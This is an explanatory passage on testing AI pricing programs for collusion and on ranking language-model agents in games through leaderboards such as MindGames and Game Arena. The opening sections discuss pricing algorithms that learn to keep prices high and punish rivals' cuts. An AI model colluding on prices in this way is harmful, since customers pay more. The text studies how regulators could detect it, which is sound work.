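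Frick's results also show why a deviation test needs to be read together with the price level. After 10,000 periods, early in training, 41% of the cuts were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end of training. Prices were still close to the competitive level, where a firm has little to gain from changing its price even if its rival never reacts.

### What a regulator could test

Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators can obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they cannot do with human managers. The researchers' forced price cut is an obvious test, but its result is easy to misread.

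According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and his co-authors showed that policies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern of an unprofitable price cut followed by a recovery in prices. They concluded that a proper test has to check every possible deviation. They checked all 16 policies available to a firm with two prices and a memory of one period, but with 15 prices the firm has more than 10²⁶⁴. With the equation for V(s), there is no need to list them, as long as the rival's policy is fixed and the number of situations is manageable.

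For larger systems, a regulator could train a new program against rivals whose policies are held fixed, as researchers did with Go programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes this method and finds that one program can learn to exploit its rival's policy if that policy is not competitive. As in Go, the new program's gain is only a lower bound on the largest gain possible.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* treats a large gain from deviating as a sign of collusion, because firms that charge the one-shot Nash price have no profitable deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead take a large gain to mean that the threat of punishment is not what keeps prices high. The two views are compatible if the first is about how high prices are and the second is about what keeps them there.

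As Chica and colleagues note, collusion is illegal under US law only if firms have an agreement, and high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by whether firms use strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. A test based on his proposal would miss firms whose programs had never learned to undercut rivals, although their customers would pay just as much.

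Regulators also need to decide whether to let the algorithms keep learning during an audit. The 17.5% gain assumes that the rival keeps its policy however long the deviator exploits it. A rival that was still learning might change its policy, and the audit does not show how fast. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits more than 100 periods away carry only about 0.6% of the total weight, so a rival that took thousands of periods to adapt would barely change the gain. One that adapted within 20 periods could remove much of it. Regulators could measure the difference by testing the programs with learning off and again with it on.

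Market data alone cannot replace such tests. Stephanie Assad and others studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Frick reports that margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors adopted it, but did not change significantly where only one station did. This suggests that the interaction between programs mattered, but it doesn't show how one program would have responded if another had cut its price and kept it low.

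## Rankings of language-model agents in games

Developers often use leaderboards to compare dozens of AI agents. The agents play many matches, and a statistical model turns the results into one rating per agent. Several leaderboards now rank language models this way in chess, poker, negotiation and other games.

### From matches to a rating

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

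*P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).*

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses, usually counting a draw as half a win. Leaderboards often report each strength γᵢ as 400 log₁₀ γᵢ, the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

TrueSkill, another common model, represents each agent with an estimate of its skill and a measure of uncertainty. It updates the estimates after each match, changing them more when the result is surprising. It also handles teams and games with more than two players.

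Either kind of rating summarises an agent's results against the pool of opponents it met. The reaction rule is that this pool does not change in response to the agent being scored. As with other frozen policies, an opponent may still respond to moves it sees during a match.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool has six players who always play Rock, three who always play Scissors and one who always plays Paper. A new entrant plays each of them once and scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An entrant that plays Paper beats six players and loses to three, for a score of +3. If the Rock players then switched to Scissors in reply, the same entrant would score −9.

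| Entrant | Original pool | After the Rock players switch to Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | +2 | +8 |
| Paper | +3 | −9 |
| Scissors | −5 | +1 |

Paper ranks first in the original pool and last in the new one. A single rating per player also predicts some matches wrongly. If the ten original players all played each other, a Bradley–Terry model would rate Paper above Scissors and predict that Paper usually wins their matches, although Scissors always does.

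### Live and frozen opponents

MindGames, a competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, used both a live pool and a frozen one. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition's 29,571 games, which involved 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games: Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields; a three-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chat before each decision; the word game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception.

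For the first three months, teams could revise their agents and return them to a live ladder. The organisers kept their own agents online for quiet periods, and some entrants inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak agents among these. For the final, the organisers reset the ratings, matched entrants mainly with each other and stopped updating the ratings of their own agents. In the division for small open-weight models, the organisers ran frozen submissions in one pool over three days. The frozen agents could still adapt within a match, since Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma last several rounds.

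Agents broke the rules less often in the final, but half of the Secret Mafia games still contained an error. The top small-model agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. Wang and colleagues conclude that this ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes. A developer could correct many of these mistakes without changing an agent's strategy, so the ranking might soon change.

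Ratings from separate pools are hard to compare. The best small-model agent in Secret Mafia won 73% of its games and had a rating of 27.2, while the best agent in the unrestricted division won 83% and had a rating of 13.9.

The organisers also released a reference set of frozen agents for testing future agents, with three for each of three games and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes. The test is easy to run and repeat, but it includes only 30 games of Colonel Blotto, so a win rate near 50% in that game has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A developer could also tune an agent to beat those few opponents.

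### Replacing opponents over time

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena ranked 39 models in ten games, using 147,015 matches played up to November 2026. Each model's weights stay fixed, but the pool of models changes as companies release new ones. It grew from 23 models to 39, and six older ones stopped playing in October.

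To save money, the system plays fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each game and estimates the confidence that one model in a pair is stronger than the other. The pair keeps its full quota of matches up to 95% confidence, and the quota shrinks towards zero above that. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their quota on average, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The whole evaluation cost about $1.4 million, compared with $3.8 million if every scheduled pair had played its full quota.

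The overall ranking gives each game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361. That gap implies Carbon would win about 59% of its matches against Argon.

The new opponents changed the ratings of unchanged models. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6, while GPT-5.2 rose from 164.1 to 176.8, so the implied chance that GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.2 fell from 70% to 65%. Part of the change may come from eight older models that received new software for playing the games, or from extra matches between existing models. The order of the models was much more stable than their ratings, and only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models swapped places.

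The choice of opponents affects a model's rating even when the pool stays the same. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back, with a scheduler that stopped uneven pairings sooner than the real one had. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. Replacing the simulated results with their expected values hardly changed the gap, so bad luck did not cause it. A model can be much stronger than an opponent in one game and only slightly stronger in another, so its overall rating depends on how many matches of each kind it plays.

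An overall rating can hide large differences between games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal first overall ratings, at 247 and 243. In direct matches at four board games, Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13, but it lost all eight chess matches and lost at poker by 82 to 118.

### Opponents that adapt during play

A company might have several language models and choose which one to use in each round of a negotiation. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested programs that make this choice, which they call selectors. They used ten open-weight models and five games, and began by having the models play each other in single rounds, repeating each pairing 300 times.

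Even closely related models behaved differently. In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 went straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. The two that swerved scored about 87 out of 100, and the 8-billion version scored 70.

That order depends on which other agents are in the pool. Suppose a share p of the pool always swerves and the rest always go straight. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, swerving earns an average of 1 + p and going straight earns 4p. Going straight therefore ranks above swerving if more than a third of the pool swerves, and below it if less than a third does.

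Mammadli and colleagues next had each selector play 300 rounds against each of the ten models. The models saw only the current round, so they could not respond to earlier ones. Selectors also played each other in a version of Cournot's market, where those that learn from results could change their choices after every round. The table gives scores out of 100 in that market, weighting profit and low running costs equally.

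| Selector | Against fixed models | Against other selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 47.7 | 72.4 |
| RouterDC | 36.2 | 59.6 |
| Causal LLM Router | 31.3 | 59.1 |
| A language model that reflects on past results | 26.9 | 40.9 |

Thompson sampling chooses each model with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, given the results so far. The two routers were designed to match questions with suitable models. Mammadli and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two tests because the opponents were different. The four selectors ranked in the same order in both tests.

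Two versions of Thompson sampling give less weight to old results, which should help against a changing opponent. Against other selectors, both did worse than the ordinary version, scoring 65.9 and 63.1. Each pairing ran only once, in one game, so this is weak evidence about adaptive opponents in general.

Knowing the opponent would also have helped in Cournot's market, where choosing the best model in hindsight for each fixed opponent would have scored 80.7, compared with 47.7 for Thompson sampling. That choice is a best response under the fixed-others rule, so a company could not count on the same score if its opponent also changed models.

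### Overfitting to a fixed pool

An agent that practises against the same opponents the leaderboard uses may learn their particular weaknesses. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind in a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. They used language models to rewrite a team's strategy code over 400 rounds of revision and kept versions that scored well.

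Two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, tested each version against a fixed set of opponents. FAMOU, the method that Li and colleagues developed, added its own best strategies to the set as it found them. It also gave more weight to the opponent it did worst against, and played 20 games per opponent instead of 3 before accepting a new champion. All three methods then played ten opponents, five of which they had not met during development. These are the win rates when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the code:

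| Method | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve would have ranked first on a leaderboard based only on games against the familiar opponents. When a different language model wrote the code, FAMOU led against both kinds of opponent.

FAMOU also tested strategies more thoroughly and used more computation, so its advantage may not come only from its growing pool. The extra games mattered because scores from three games per opponent barely correlated (0.11) with scores from longer tests. In a competition against other teams' programs, Li and colleagues came first in the round-robin on real boats and third in simulation, which is further evidence that the strategy worked against unfamiliar opponents.

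The fixed-others rule applies within each test even when the pool grows. Earlier champions keep their strategies when a new strategy beats them, but the growing pool becomes harder to beat with a single trick.

One MindGames team had a similar problem. Its trained agents adapted too closely to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and ended up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The pricing programs that cooperated much less with new partners had a comparable problem.

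Some benchmarks let an agent study the pool of opponents. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs for 12 games from a student competition and compete against 1,920 archived programs written by humans. An agent could pick opponents for up to 128 practice matches and watch the replays. It could also test its program against the full pool up to 16 times, and its best result counted. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games.

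Yang and colleagues kept the human programs and their ratings fixed, so the evaluation measures how well an agent can improve a program against opponents that don't change. Students in the original competition could revise their programs too, so a first place doesn't show that the AI agent would have stayed ahead if they had responded.

### Holding past opponents fixed to credit a change

If every agent is changing at once, it is hard to tell whether a revision helped. Suppose an agent earns 10 per game and adopts a revision that would raise this to 12 against the same opponents. Its opponents improve at the same time, which lowers its earnings by 3, so it earns 9. The agent might discard a useful revision because its earnings fell.

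Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, designed a method called OASE to prevent this. Each agent has a library of written advice that a language model follows when it plays. In each generation, another language model proposes changes to the library. OASE plays the old and new versions against the same past opponents, with the same random events, and averages the difference:

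*Δ = (1/m) Σ [u(new, ωₖ, ξₖ) − u(old, ωₖ, ξₖ)]*

Here ωₖ is a set of opponents drawn from recent generations, ξₖ stands for the random events in the game, and m is the number of comparisons. The agent adopts a revision only if Δ is above a preset threshold. In the example, the old version would earn 7 against the improved opponents and the new one 9, so the comparison would correctly measure the revision's gain as 2.

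Using the same random events for both versions usually makes the estimate more precise. If a player draws a good hand, both versions benefit, and the luck largely cancels out. Choosing opponents from several generations makes an agent less likely to adopt a trick that works only against the latest ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a method in which agents revise their advice after reflecting on their own results. In a four-bidder auction where the equilibrium is to bid 75% of the item's value to the bidder, the agents started with a rule of bidding 90%. At the end, the estimated gain from switching to a better response was 0.010 with OASE and 0.049 with the other method. OASE also ended slightly closer to equilibrium in a version of Cournot's market (0.065 compared with 0.077). OASE accepted far fewer revisions in both games.

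OASE measures how well a revision does against past opponents. The result may differ against the next generation, because all agents adopt their revisions at the same time. If past opponents mostly played Rock, several agents could each find that Paper does better and switch to it, then draw with each other instead of winning. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the best possible response or always reaches an equilibrium.

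### Ranking agents by an equilibrium

Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. People's combined preferences can violate this even when each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three chatbots, from best to worst, A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

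NashEval, a method that Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, looks for a set of winners instead of a single order. It imagines a game between two players who each choose an agent, possibly at random. If one player chooses agent j and the other chooses agent k, the first player's payoff is

*A(j, k) = P(people prefer j to k) − P(people prefer k to j).*

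The game is zero-sum, and the winners are the agents that a player chooses with positive probability in equilibrium. With the three chatbots, each player chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3, so all three are winners.

The method calculates separate winners for each context, such as a type of question. People usually compare only a few agents in any one context, so Ma and colleagues correct the estimated payoffs for errors in predicting the missing comparisons. They also add a penalty that ensures a single equilibrium and can account for the cost of using each agent.

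In the basic game, without the penalty, Rock, Paper and Scissors each receive a total probability of 1/3, however many copies of each are in the pool, so six copies of Rock no longer put Paper at the top of the ranking.

Here each player chooses an agent, and the agents themselves do not change. As in other two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium protects a player even if the opponent reacts, because no agent on the list can beat the equilibrium mixture on average. However, a newly added agent can beat it. If someone adds a move to Rock-Paper-Scissors that beats Rock and Scissors but loses to Paper, the new equilibrium gives Paper, Scissors and the new move 1/3 each, and Rock is no longer a winner. Improving an existing agent could have the same effect.

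The equilibrium also describes how someone could choose between agents, but perhaps no one chooses that way. A company that must pick one chatbot learns only that A, B and C are all defensible. If most of its competitors use A, it would do better to use C, which people prefer to A. The two players exist only in the calculation, so Ma and colleagues do not assume that the evaluated agents reason about each other.

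### Choosing a score for a deployment

A fixed pool of opponents makes a test repeatable. If a developer runs the old and new versions of an agent against the same opponents, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the agent. The developer can also add one agent without replaying every earlier match. With a live pool, a rating can change while the agent stays the same, as GPT-5.5's did.

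When agents are scored against a fixed pool of opponents, developers can tune their agents to that pool, and its mix of opponents may differ from the one an agent will meet in use. The score also leaves out how others might respond to the agent's success. Keeping some opponents secret can reduce the tuning, and weighting opponents by how common they are can reduce the mismatch, but neither accounts for those responses.

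| Kind of score | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Rating against a frozen pool | Is the new version better than the old one against these opponents? |
| Rating against a pool that organisers refresh | How does this model compare with the others now available? |
| Results against secret opponents | Does the agent do well against opponents it was not tuned to beat? |
| Results against learning opponents | How does the agent do while these particular learners adjust to it? |
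| Equilibrium over a list of agents | Which mixture of agents is safe if a rival may choose any agent on the list? |

An agent's exploitability answers a further question: how much someone could gain by studying it and looking for its weaknesses.

Rankings based on wins can also mislead when agents could gain by cooperating. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects beats tit-for-tat by 12 to 9 and would rank above it, even though two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each when they play each other. MindGames counted only the highest total in a Prisoner's Dilemma match as a win, and Game Arena records each negotiation as a win, draw or loss. A company that wants a negotiating agent to reach profitable deals should compare agents by average payoff instead.

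To find out how other developers would respond to a new agent, an evaluator could show them its matches, let them revise their own agents, and then score the new agent again without changing it. The first stage of MindGames allowed such revisions, but every team could revise at once, so the ratings do not show how much any one agent's rating fell because others responded to it.
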